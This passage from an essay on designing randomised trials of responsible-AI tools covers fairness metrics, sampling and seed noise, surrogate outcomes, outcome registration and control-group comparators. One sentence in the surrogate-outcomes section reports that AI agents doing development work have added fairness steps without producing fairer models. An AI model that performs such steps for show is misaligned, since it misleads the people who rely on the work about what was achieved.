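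A reminder about bias could plausibly reduce variance in predictions by making engineers more careful in general, for example in checking that their models had not fitted quirks of the training sample. General care does not correct for people missing from a skewed sample. That takes a specific technique, which the technical paper was meant to teach. Engineers who understood the paper did reduce bias, though most did not follow its advice.

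The test data also contained an audit. Some candidates were identical except for their gender, so any difference between their predicted scores came from the model's use of gender. This is a clean test of one kind of discrimination, but its result can conflict with the average error. A model that ignores gender and relies on occupation will pass the audit, but may still underestimate women if the sample contained few women in well-paid technical jobs. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, the models of data scientists who dropped race and kept ZIP code would have passed a similar audit for race. Conversely, a model that adds a few points to women's scores to correct for the skew in the sample would fail the audit, even though its predictions for women would be more accurate.

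Whether the reminder worked therefore depends on the measure. In the trial's public registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) named one primary outcome, the accuracy of the predictions "for both groups". They did not say whether the groups were men and women or students and freelancers. They said they would use performance "to measure and compare bias", and left blank the fields for secondary outcomes and the smallest detectable effect.

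The reminder worked by the registered measure but mostly did not by the one in the study's title. The researchers were right to separate bias from variance, because accuracy alone would have given a misleading answer to their question. The public part of the registry entry mentions the incentives and the comparison between male and other programmers, but not the separation of bias from variance, the gender audit, the hours worked or the implicit bias test, all of which appear in the 2020 summary. The part closed to the public may contain a fuller plan. The entry dates from 20 May 2019, 17 days after the stated start of the intervention, so it preceded the autumn round of the experiment but not the start of the spring round.

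### Fairness metrics that disagree

Many AI systems make yes-or-no decisions and do not predict a score. Researchers often compare such decisions across groups with one of three metrics, described here for a model that approves loans:

- The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in the share of applicants approved.
- The equal opportunity difference is the gap in the true positive rate (TPR), the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves.
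- The average odds difference is the mean of the gap in the true positive rate and the gap in the false positive rate (FPR), the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom the model approves.

Another common measure is precision, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. Dong and colleagues used the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision.

Suppose a control team and a treated team each build a lending model, and researchers test both models on the same 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The figures are invented.

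| | Control model, group A | Control model, group B | Treated model, group A | Treated model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 600 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 480 | 180 | 480 | 240 |
| Uncreditworthy and approved | 80 | 30 | 80 | 140 |
| Share approved | 56% | 21% | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
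| Precision | 86% | 86% | 86% | 63% |

The treated team's model is fairer on all three metrics in the list. The demographic parity difference falls from 35 points to 18, the equal opportunity difference from 20 to zero, and the average odds difference from 18 to zero. But the gap in precision rises from zero to 23 points, and the ratio of the groups' false discovery rates, which Dong and colleagues used, goes from 1 (perfect equality) to 2.6. Two trials could therefore test the same tool on the same models and reach opposite conclusions because they used different metrics.

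This follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are creditworthy. In a group of *N* people, the model approves *pN* × TPR creditworthy applicants and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR others. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*)

When two groups have different base rates, a model with the same TPR and precision for both must have different false positive rates. If it instead has the same TPR and FPR for both, as the treated team's model does, its precision must differ between them. A useful model can equalise all three only by approving no uncreditworthy applicants. A team that narrows one gap will therefore often widen another.

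The treated team's model approves loans for 60 more creditworthy people in group B, but also for 110 more people who are likely to default, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. Which model is better for the group depends on how we weigh these effects, and we can't determine that statistically.

A gap can also close because a model gets worse. A model that rejects everyone or approves everyone has a difference of zero on all three metrics in the list. The average odds difference can also be zero when one group does worse on both kinds of error. If that group's true positive rate is ten points lower and its false positive rate is ten points higher, the two differences cancel out unless the researchers take absolute values first. It is safer to report each group's error rates next to the gap.

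### Gaps that come from small samples

Error rates are estimates, and for a small group they are poor ones. Suppose that a model would, in the long run, approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in both of two groups, and that the test data contain 100 creditworthy people from one group and 1,000 from the other. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.042

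or about four percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the smaller group, so adding more people from the larger one would hardly help.

Developers usually want to know the size of a gap rather than which group it favours, so many report its absolute value. Positive and negative errors then no longer cancel. With a standard error of 4.2 points, the absolute gap averages 4.2 × √(2/π) ≈ 3.4 points even when the model treats the two groups identically.

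In a trial, this can hide a real improvement. If a tool reduced the true gap from five points to zero, the measured absolute gap would fall, on average, only from about 5.5 to 3.3, so the trial would miss more than half of the benefit. Using the signed difference avoids the problem if every team's model favours the same group. But if some models favour one group and some the other, a tool that narrowed gaps in both directions might show no average effect on the signed difference.

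The problem gets worse with more groups. A common summary is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which picks out the luckiest and unluckiest groups. With ten groups of 100 creditworthy people each, all with a true rate of 80%, that difference averages about 12 percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward error affects every summary of group gaps that they found in research papers and open-source software. It is easiest to correct when the summary is the variance of the groups' rates, because the expected excess has a simple formula:

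expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

Researchers can estimate the last term and subtract it. They usually calculate a margin of error for the result by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test data and recalculating. Lum and colleagues found that this adds a second layer of sampling noise, which leaves the confidence intervals centred too high. They derived an estimator that subtracts both layers and tried it on a standard dataset of US incomes, where some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members. The uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences in performance between groups. The corrected one did not, so the data could not show that the model was unfair, though it may have been.

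Small samples are even more of a problem when the outcome is whether a model passes a fixed threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment that split two standard datasets, the US incomes and a set of criminal records, into training and test portions in 20 random ways. For one small group, a rule that flagged any gap in approval rates above a fixed threshold detected unfairness in roughly half of the splits. A test that took the group's size into account gave the same answer every time. If a trial used the fixed threshold to count how many teams' models passed for such a group, the result would depend mostly on chance.

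### Training the same model twice

A bigger test set reduces the noise in measuring a model, but the model itself also depends partly on chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two teams with identical code and data can get different models if they use different seeds.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much this matters for speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They further trained a released speech-to-text model on 460 hours of recordings six times, changing only the seed. They compared the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, across groups of speakers. The rate was highest for Black speakers, and for them it varied by 4.7 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% interval, calculated from one trained model, was only 1.8 points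 wide. It reflects uncertainty about which recordings happen to be in the test set but does not include the variation between training runs.

On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points, so the developers would not have noticed anything wrong. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, the error rates differed by 8.6 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst.

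For comparison, Ginjala and colleagues also varied a design choice, how heavily the model compresses the audio. In a balanced set of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. For the gaps between age groups and between men and women, the shares were roughly reversed. Training on 960 hours, with more varied recordings, also weakened the seed's effect. The seed mattered more than compression on 23 of 30 combinations of group and metric at 460 hours, and on 6 at 960 hours.

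Part of the variation between seeds also came from differences in accuracy. The researchers compared accents by dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's. This ratio followed the model's overall error rate so closely that adjusting for overall error removed almost all of the ratio's variation. A trial that used this ratio as its outcome could easily mistake a change in accuracy for a change in fairness.

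Some systems' results hardly vary between random seeds. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs of a method that adjusts an early-warning system's predictions after training. The results for gender and residency were the same in every run. For age, only the smallest group's figures changed, by at most half a percentage point. The method chose which group to help by counting the members of each, and the seed doesn't affect that count. Ginjala and colleagues reasonably advise researchers to estimate seed noise for each setting instead of using a figure from another.

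The choice of training data also adds random variation. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), researchers trained 10,000 classifiers, each on a new random sample of 1,000 records, and found that three fairness metrics varied widely between samples.

Random assignment prevents seeds from systematically favouring either arm of a trial, so on a signed measure they cause noise and not bias. The noise can still be expensive. If each team trains its model several times and has its own test sample, then

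variance of a team's average gap = variance between teams + seed variance / number of runs + test-sample variance

Suppose that the three standard deviations are 5, 4 and 4.2 points. With one run per team, the variance is 25 + 16 + 17.6 = 58.6. If the investigators retrain each team's model with five seeds and test it on 5,000 creditworthy people from each group, the variance falls to 25 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 28.8. The trial would then need only about half as many teams. The extra computing is worthwhile, since computing time is usually much easier to get than teams. But retraining requires the teams to hand over their code and training data, not just a finished model or a list of predictions.

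### One hidden dataset for every team

Fairness figures reported by the teams themselves would be the simplest system outcomes to collect, but they would rarely be comparable because teams use different data, groups and definitions. Even two teams with the same model could report different results. In the lending example, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a precision of 86% if 60% of applicants are creditworthy, but only 63% if 30% of them are.

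Self-reported figures could also favour the treated group. If developers use a fairness toolkit to measure a gap and to reduce it on the same data, some of the improvement will come from overfitting to that data, so the improvement will be smaller on new cases. Control teams without the toolkit have less opportunity to overstate their results in this way. They may also have no fairness figures to report, and if only the control teams that care about fairness calculate them, the comparison reintroduces the selection bias that random assignment removed.

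The investigators should therefore test every model themselves, on one dataset that no team has used. Cowgill and colleagues did this with their 20,000 people. They gave the engineers these people's biographical details but not their scores, and tested the models from every arm on the same people. The test set was also representative of the population, unlike the biased training sample. Models that reproduced the training sample's skew would have looked accurate on test data with the same skew.

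A shared dataset also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that two models each approve 80 of the same 100 creditworthy people and disagree about ten of them. The 90 people on whom they agree don't contribute to the difference in approval rates, so the standard error of that difference is √10 / 100, or 3.2 percentage points. If the researchers had tested each model on a separate sample of 100, the standard error would be 5.7 percentage points.

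Adding more teams does not remove all of the error, because every team's system is tested on the same 100 people. If a kind of model that the tool encourages happens to work well on those people, the whole treated group will score better. The remedy is a larger test set, especially for the smallest group.

Even a large dataset represents only one task. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common advice on building fair models still works when the data change slightly. The researchers inferred from US income data which characteristics influence which. The data could not settle some of the directions, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse, so they generated artificial datasets from two versions of these relationships that fitted the data equally well. In one version, leaving out working hours and marital status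 increased the equal opportunity difference by 0.15, although leaving out some other characteristics reduced it. In the other version, every omission they tried reduced the difference. A tool that recommended using all the available characteristics could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which dataset the investigators had chosen, so several hidden datasets would be better than one.

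Teams in a company build different products, so no single dataset will suit them all. The investigators could give every team the same extra assignment, which would make the results comparable but turn the trial into a test of efficacy. They could instead collect new cases for each product after the team has finished its model, and score all the models with the same code. The results would be noisier, because some products are harder to make fair than others, but they would concern systems people actually use.

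### Choosing the metric afterwards

Hiding the test data stops teams from tuning their results to it, but investigators can still choose which results to report. Five fairness metrics and four characteristics, such as gender, race, age and disability, give 20 possible comparisons between a treated and a control group. If the tool has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers this chance, but investigators can also choose whether to use ratios or differences, where to set approval thresholds and how to merge small groups.

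*Fairness Hacking* (2023) names the practice and distinguishes two forms. In the intra-metric form, someone keeps to one metric and searches through people's characteristics. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob judge a loan algorithm by the same metric, and each finds a characteristic for which it is biased against them. This form is a version of *p*-hacking, which means running many tests and reporting the ones that came out as hoped. In the inter-metric form, someone searches through the metrics. Deng and colleagues' practitioners did this to defend a product when they ran every metric in a toolkit and picked some to justify the model, and investigators could do the same to defend a tool.

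Switching metrics is the harder problem to detect, because the chosen result can be real. In the lending example, the treated team's model does have a smaller gap in true positive rates and a larger gap in precision, so whoever picks the metric after seeing the results also decides whether the tool is judged to have worked. A larger sample would make both findings more certain, and both would remain significant after the usual corrections for multiple tests.

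Honest researchers can also let results influence their choice of measure, though to a lesser degree. Ginjala and colleagues measured the gap in error rates between ethnic groups in two ways, using the same nine runs. When they divided the difference between the highest and lowest error rates by the overall rate, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap (p = 0.009). When they divided the highest rate by the lowest, the seed accounted for 53% (p = 0.07). They report both and say that they had fixed the first as their main measure before seeing any results. But their rule was to keep it only if the variation between seeds was at least 1.5 times the variation between compression levels. The choice therefore depended partly on the results, so the smaller p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

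## Choosing the primary outcome

A trial of a responsible AI tool can produce dozens of results, but its conclusion should rest on one outcome named in advance. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define this primary outcome as the one researchers consider most important and feasible for judging whether an intervention works. The primary outcome also determines how many teams the trial needs. Importance and feasibility tend to conflict because serious harm from an AI system is rare and comes late, while the outcomes that are easy to count occur long before any harm.

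### From opening a toolkit to preventing harm

If a tool reduces harm, it does so by changing first what developers do, then the model they build, and then what the company releases. Researchers can measure outcomes at any of these points.

| What researchers measure | Example for a fairness toolkit | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Share of teams that run it | Available within days | The control group has no tool to use, so there is nothing to compare |
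| Practice | Share of releases that teams audit for gaps in error rates | Needs few teams; responds quickly | Teams may audit and change nothing |
| Model | Gap in true positive rates on hidden data | Does not depend on developers' word | Noisy, and tied to one task and one metric |
| Deployment | Whether the company releases, restricts or cancels the system | Includes decisions not to release | Managers, customers and deadlines affect it too |
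| Harm | Serious incidents after release | It is what people care about | Rare, slow and hard to trace to a cause |

Most existing measures concern the model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 papers. Of these, 57% assessed a model and 43% its output (some assessed both), while 25% assessed how users interact with a system. The researchers distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm (such as a gap in loan approval rates), from the harm people then experience (such as being refused a loan they could have repaid). They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to a harm users experienced.

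### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

A surrogate outcome is an early or easy measure that researchers use in place of the one that matters. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a test for an effect on a surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. *Informed decision‐making* (2022) sets out the conditions this requires. Suppose that the surrogate is whether a team audits a release, and the real outcome is whether the release causes a serious incident. In plain words:

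- Audited releases must have a different risk of an incident from unaudited ones.
- Among releases with the same audit status, the risk must be the same in both arms of the trial.
- If the tool changes how many releases teams audit, the average risk must change as well.

The second condition is the demanding one. Write *T* for an incident, *S* for an audit and *Z* for the arm of the trial, and it becomes

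P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

An audit the tool prompts must therefore protect people as effectively as one the team would have done anyway, and the tool must not affect incidents in any other way. The invented figures below, for 1,000 releases in each arm, show what happens when these conditions do not both hold.

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Audited releases | 400 | 800 |
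| Incidents among them | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.75%) |
| Unaudited releases | 600 | 200 |
| Incidents among them | 18 (3%) | 6 (3%) |
| All incidents | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

The tool doubles the number of audits but prevents no incidents. In the control arm, 400 releases come from careful teams that audit their models and fix what they find. The tool gets other teams to audit another 400, but those teams file the results and release the same models at the same 3% risk. Audited releases are safer than unaudited ones in both arms, so auditing looks like a good surrogate for incidents. An analyst who applied the control arm's rates to the treated arm would predict that the incident rate had halved, from 2% to 1%.

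Something similar happened in one of the largest checklist trials. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, randomised 120 health facilities in matched pairs. In half of them, coaches helped staff use a World Health Organization checklist of practices known to save lives. After two months, birth attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73% of the 18 practices that observers recorded, against 42% in the control facilities. But among more than 157,000 women, the share of births followed within a week by a death or a severe maternal complication was 15.1% in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the control facilities.

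In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020) later analysed 3,274 of the observed births and found that each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. If the practices had caused that difference, the five or six extra practices in the coached facilities should have cut the odds by roughly three quarters, but the trial found no significant reduction. Part of the association was reverse causation, since staff generally do not weigh a baby who has died, and part may have been due to better facilities.

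As Semrau and colleagues insist, the trial does not show that the practices are useless, because each is supported by its own evidence. Some gains may have been too small to have an effect, and others did not extend to the next step. Attendants measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Similarly, an AI development team might audit a model without fixing it. AI agents doing development work have also added fairness steps without producing fairer models.

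Manyara and colleagues say that researchers need two kinds of evidence to validate a surrogate. Individuals with better surrogate results must have better real outcomes, and trials with larger effects on the surrogate must show larger effects on the real outcome. The birth data provide only the first kind. Even in cancer research, where validation studies are common, a review they cite found that for 52% of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate had only a low correlation with treatment effects on survival. A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may not be valid for another, so evidence validating a surrogate for fairness toolkits would not automatically apply to ethics training.

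Prentice's conditions are strict, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (2015) calls the standard "probably unrealistic". A common version, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* (2011) applies to a multiple sclerosis drug, also requires a significant effect on the real outcome, so researchers must run at least one trial big enough to measure that outcome before they can use a surrogate instead. Judging by the measures Rismani and colleagues collected, nobody has run such a trial for AI development, so a trial that finds more audits or smaller gaps has not yet shown less harm.

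### Why trials can seldom use harm itself

Serious incidents are too rare for most trials. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives the usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* cases in each arm:

*n* = (*z*₁₋α/₂ + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first *z* is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall in serious incidents from 2% to 1% of releases, a trial needs

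*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 releases per arm

If the primary outcome is serious incidents, a trial would need about 2,300 releases per arm to detect a checklist that halves the rate from 2% of releases to 1%. With fifty teams in each arm, each making ten releases a year, that would take more than four and a half years. Halving serious incidents is also a lot to expect of a checklist. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 releases per arm.

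Even these figures are too low if releases by the same team tend to succeed or fail together. Semrau and colleagues planned a trial of almost 172,000 women to detect a fall from 6% to 5.1%. That is more than eight times what the formula gives, partly because births at the same facility tend to have similar outcomes.

By contrast, the formula gives only about 20 releases per arm to detect a rise in audits from 40% to 80%. The sample size needed for a model's error gap falls in between. If gaps vary between teams with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, the corresponding formula for averages gives about 50 teams per arm to detect a three-point reduction.

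Incidents are also hard to count fairly. Deng and colleagues report that more practitioners now record failures and users' complaints in internal databases. These could supply the data, but a tool that encourages developers to look for problems may increase the number they record. In the childbirth trial, call-centre staff who did not know which facilities had the programme collected most of the outcomes, and the researchers traced 99.7% of the women who took part. An AI company, by contrast, often can't identify everyone its system has harmed. For example, someone refused a loan because of a model's error may never find out about the error.

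A sensible rule is to choose the outcome closest to harm that the trial has enough teams to measure. For a fairness toolkit, this will usually be error rates on hidden data. For a dataset template, it might be how often developers reject unsuitable data. Researchers should still record incidents as a secondary outcome, because they may be able to combine the incident data with data from other trials.

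### Several outcomes at once

Testing several outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with five outcomes each needs a *p*-value below 0.01. Holm's method controls the same risk but loses less statistical power. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, Bonferroni counts only the first result as significant, while Holm also counts the second because 0.012 is below 0.0125. Both methods require a larger trial. Testing an outcome at the 1% level instead of the 5% level takes about 50% more teams to keep 80% power.

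Researchers can avoid the correction for multiple tests by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They might test audits first, then the error gap, then incidents, each at the full 5% significance level, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. This suits a tool that can affect incidents only by changing audits and then the error gap. But if the result for audits isn't significant, the researchers can't make confirmatory claims about the other two outcomes.

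If a tool should count as successful only when it achieves two things, such as a smaller gap and quicker correction of errors, researchers can require a significant result on both, as co-primary outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that this lowers the risk of wrongly declaring success but may raise the risk of missing a real benefit. For example, if two outcomes are independent and the trial has 80% power for each, the chance of detecting both effects is 64%.

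A composite outcome combines several events, for example any release that leads to a complaint, a privacy breach or a withdrawal. It needs only one statistical test and gives the trial more events to count, but the most common component can dominate the result. Suppose 9% of releases in the control arm draw only a minor complaint and another 1% cause serious harm, compared with 6% and 2% in the treated arm. The composite falls from 10% to 8% even though serious harm has doubled. In the childbirth trial, about 12% of women had a severe complication and fewer than 5% of births ended in a baby's death, so the complications made up most of the composite. Scores that add up practices have the same weakness. On the checklist that Dong and colleagues used, tuning a model's settings counted as much as auditing it for bias. Researchers should report every component as well as the total.

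### Costs, cancelled releases and follow-up

A tool can make a model fairer and still not be worth using, because it may also increase the model's error, take up staff time or cause delays. Rismani and colleagues list a measure called the "price of fairness", which is how much a model's error increases when developers reduce a gap between groups.

To show that a tool does not reduce accuracy too much, researchers can name the largest loss they would accept, perhaps one percentage point, and require the confidence interval to exclude any larger loss. They also need to decide how to treat cancelled releases, since a cancellation can be a success if the team discovered that the system was dangerous, or a waste if the paperwork took too long.

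Cancellations can distort the other outcomes too. Suppose each arm plans 1,000 releases, and treated teams cancel 400 low-risk ones that would have caused two incidents. Total incidents fall from 20 to 18, but the rate per release rises from 2% to 3%. Cancellations can also make an intervention look better than it is. If treated teams cancel their least fair models, the average fairness gap among released models shrinks even though no model has improved. Researchers should count incidents per planned project and, where a prototype exists, test the cancelled models too.

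Follow-up should continue after the people running the intervention have left. In the coached facilities, adherence fell from 73% of practices at month 2 to 62% at month 12, four months after coaching ended, while the control facilities went from 42% to 44%. Staff used the checklist at 57% of admissions during the coaching and at 17% by month 12. Stopping the trial at month 2 would have shown a gain of 31 percentage points, but the lasting gain was at most 18. For an AI team, the first model it starts after the training sessions end is probably a better test than the one it was building during them.

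### Writing the choice down

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend that researchers who run trials of deployed machine learning systems publicly register their outcomes and analysis before collecting data. AI conferences do not require this, so Wilder and Zhou propose requiring authors to at least declare whether they did. This advice applies equally to trials on developers. They also want researchers to explain why a convenient measure, such as the clicks a platform already logs, is informative about people's welfare.

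The registered outcome has to be specific. Examples from Manyara and colleagues divide an outcome into five parts, which for a fairness toolkit could be:

- **Domain:** fairness of lending decisions.
- **Measurement:** true positive rates for women and men on a hidden dataset.
- **Metric:** the signed difference at release.
- **Aggregation:** the mean across teams.
- **Time point:** the first model that each team starts after training ends.

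Cowgill and colleagues' registered outcome, accuracy "for both groups", was much looser, and their reminder improved accuracy mainly by cutting variance and not bias.

If the primary outcome isn't registered in advance, researchers can make a failed trial look successful by changing it. The FDA, as quoted by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes drug companies' past attempts to do this as "usually plausible on their face". Researchers can still run unplanned analyses after registration, and these can be valuable if they are labelled as unplanned. Registration doesn't improve a poorly chosen outcome, but a small pilot beforehand helps by showing whether teams can supply the data.

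### Who decides what counts as success

In the earlier lending example, statistics alone could not settle which model was better for group B, so someone has to choose.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose the primary outcome, because they know what a team can change in six months. It would be unfair to call a documentation template a failure because loan defaults stayed the same. But toolmakers may choose an outcome that their tool is bound to improve, and developers' priorities differ from other people's. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which a representative sample of the US public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. What practitioners value in a survey may also differ from what they do at work. Boufaied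 (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries and found that other goals often take priority over fairness.

Berman and colleagues argue that people whom a system could harm should help decide whether a tool works, and perhaps help design the trial. They leave open how to do this. Affected people disagree, the few who attend a meeting may not represent the rest, and they may choose an outcome that no feasible trial could measure. One workable division of labour is for affected people to say which harms matter, researchers to find measures of them, and developers to identify the burdens of using the tool.

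Berman and colleagues also worry about agreeing on a single measure. They cite critics of "learning outcomes" in education, who argue that these measures can end up reflecting test-taking skill, ignore differences between subjects and discourage new ideas. Measures used in AI can be gamed too. A common rule of thumb requires the selection rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of that of the most advantaged group, and a lender could meet it by approving extra applicants from the disadvantaged group at random. Deng and colleagues report that good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which gives them a reason to fill in templates whether or not anyone uses the documentation. Hiding the test data makes gaming harder within a trial, but it can't stop toolmakers from designing for whichever metric becomes standard.

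### A shared minimum

Medicine uses core outcome sets as a compromise between one compulsory measure and a free choice. *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development* (2017) defines a core outcome set as an agreed minimum list of outcomes that all trials in an area should measure and report. Before such sets, trials of the same condition often measured different things. Williamson (2013), in *The comet initiative*, writes that many reviews had to leave out key studies that did not report the relevant outcomes, and that the outcomes researchers measured were not always important to patients. A core set also makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, because readers know which outcomes to expect.

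Researchers usually agree on a set of outcomes by surveying patients and clinicians in several rounds (a Delphi survey) and then holding a meeting. Manyara and colleagues used the same procedure for their reporting checklist. In the first round, 195 people rated proposed items from 1 to 9. An item passed if at least 70% of raters scored it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or lower. After a second round, participants at a meeting voted on the four items still in dispute and kept two.

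A core outcome set is a minimum, so it is less likely than a single measure to narrow the field. *Core outcome sets and systematic reviews* (2016) stresses that researchers should keep measuring other outcomes relevant to their topic. A core set would still direct money and attention towards the outcomes it includes. A chatbot and a lending model could hardly share a set, so AI would probably need one for each kind of system, as medicine has for each condition.

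For fairness tools in lending, the set could include the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, staff hours, planned and cancelled releases, and serious incidents. Readers could calculate any of the competing fairness metrics from the decision counts. Common definitions would also make rare harms easier to study. Twelve trials with 200 releases in each arm could together detect a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1%, if the releases were independent and every trial counted incidents in the same way.

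## What the control group receives

The result of a trial is a difference between two groups, so it depends on what the control group receives as much as on the tool. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a fairness toolkit helps the teams that build its lending models. Teams in the toolkit arm get the software and a two-hour training session, and the primary outcome is the gap in true positive rates between men and women on hidden data. The bank has at least six options for what the control teams receive, and the difference between the groups means something different under each.

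| What the control teams receive | Question the trial answers | Who would want the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: no fairness tools, guidance or review | Can the toolkit narrow the gap at all? | The toolkit's designers, before they develop it further |
| Usual practice | Does the toolkit narrow the gap when the bank adds it to what teams already do? | The bank's managers, before they introduce it |
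| A neutral two-hour session, for example on documenting code | Does the toolkit do more than the same amount of time and attention? | Researchers who study why tools work |
| A plain reminder to compare error rates for men and women | Does the toolkit do more than a one-line email? | Whoever pays for the toolkit |
| A rival toolkit | Which toolkit narrows the gap more? | A bank that has already decided to buy one |
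| The same toolkit a year later | What does a team gain this year by not having to wait? | A bank that will introduce the toolkit anyway and can choose how fast |

Researchers who test behavioural treatments, such as counselling, have argued about this choice for decades. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) presents the advice of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened to settle such disputes. The panel recommends choosing the comparator that best serves the trial's main purpose, and only then considering barriers such as cost or ethical objections. If a barrier rules that comparator out and any substitute would answer a different question, the researchers should rethink the trial rather than just swap comparators. The panel also suspects that many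 arguments about comparators are about the trial's purpose. For instance, a reviewer who tells the bank to replace usual practice with a neutral session is asking for a trial with a different purpose.

### One toolkit, six effects

Some comparators improve the outcome by themselves, a property the NIH panel calls formidability. In the invented figures below, the toolkit teams always finish with an average gap of five percentage points, and only the control teams' treatment changes. Control teams also keep up their usual practice, except those that get nothing. If gaps vary between teams with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, as in the earlier example, a trial needs about 457 / effect² teams in each arm for 80% power.

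| What the control teams receive | Their average gap | Effect of the toolkit | Teams needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 4 points | About 30 |
| The same toolkit later | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | About 75 |
| Usual practice | 7 points | 2 points | About 115 |
| A neutral session | 6.5 points | 1.5 points | About 200 |
| A reminder | 6 points | 1 point | About 460 |
| A rival toolkit | 5.5 points | 0.5 points | About 1,800 |

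A toolmaker who wants an impressive result from a small trial will therefore compare the toolkit with no intervention. Readers also can't rank tools by their published effects unless the comparators were similar. A checklist that narrows the gap by two points more than usual practice does may be better than a toolkit that narrows it by three points more than no intervention does.

Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, examined 172 trials of ways to help people stop smoking. Researchers who tested elaborate programmes, such as counselling by a psychologist, typically gave their control groups more elaborate help too, which hid some of the programmes' advantage. The team used a statistical model to estimate what the trials would have found if every control group had received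 the same support. They estimated that, compared with no support, self-help materials made people 1.33 times as likely to quit, and group sessions led by psychologists made them 2.06 times as likely.

A weak comparator can be reasonable early in a tool's development, when the main danger is that researchers abandon a promising idea because it failed to beat a strong alternative. Later, when companies are deciding whether to adopt the tool, the main danger is that they adopt something useless. The NIH panel therefore accepts weak comparators in early trials and wants stronger ones in later trials.

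### Nothing now, or the same toolkit later

In a laboratory, researchers can come close to giving the control group nothing, as Harrison and colleagues did with the data scientists who saw no notes. This is much harder in a workplace. Freedland, Mohr and colleagues, in *Usual and Unusual Care* (2011), point out that a true no-treatment group must not get the treatment, or any other treatment for the same problem, from anyone. Fairlearn is free to download, so the bank would have to block it and also suspend its own reviews of lending models. Few banks would agree to that, so a workplace trial that claims to compare a tool with nothing has probably compared it with usual practice.

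Promising control teams the same toolkit later makes them easier to recruit, but waiting for it can change what they do. The NIH panel cites meta-analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people assigned to no treatment or a placebo. They may have put off helping themselves because they expected treatment. A lending team that expects a fairness toolkit in the spring might similarly postpone its own checks, which would make the toolkit look more effective than it is.

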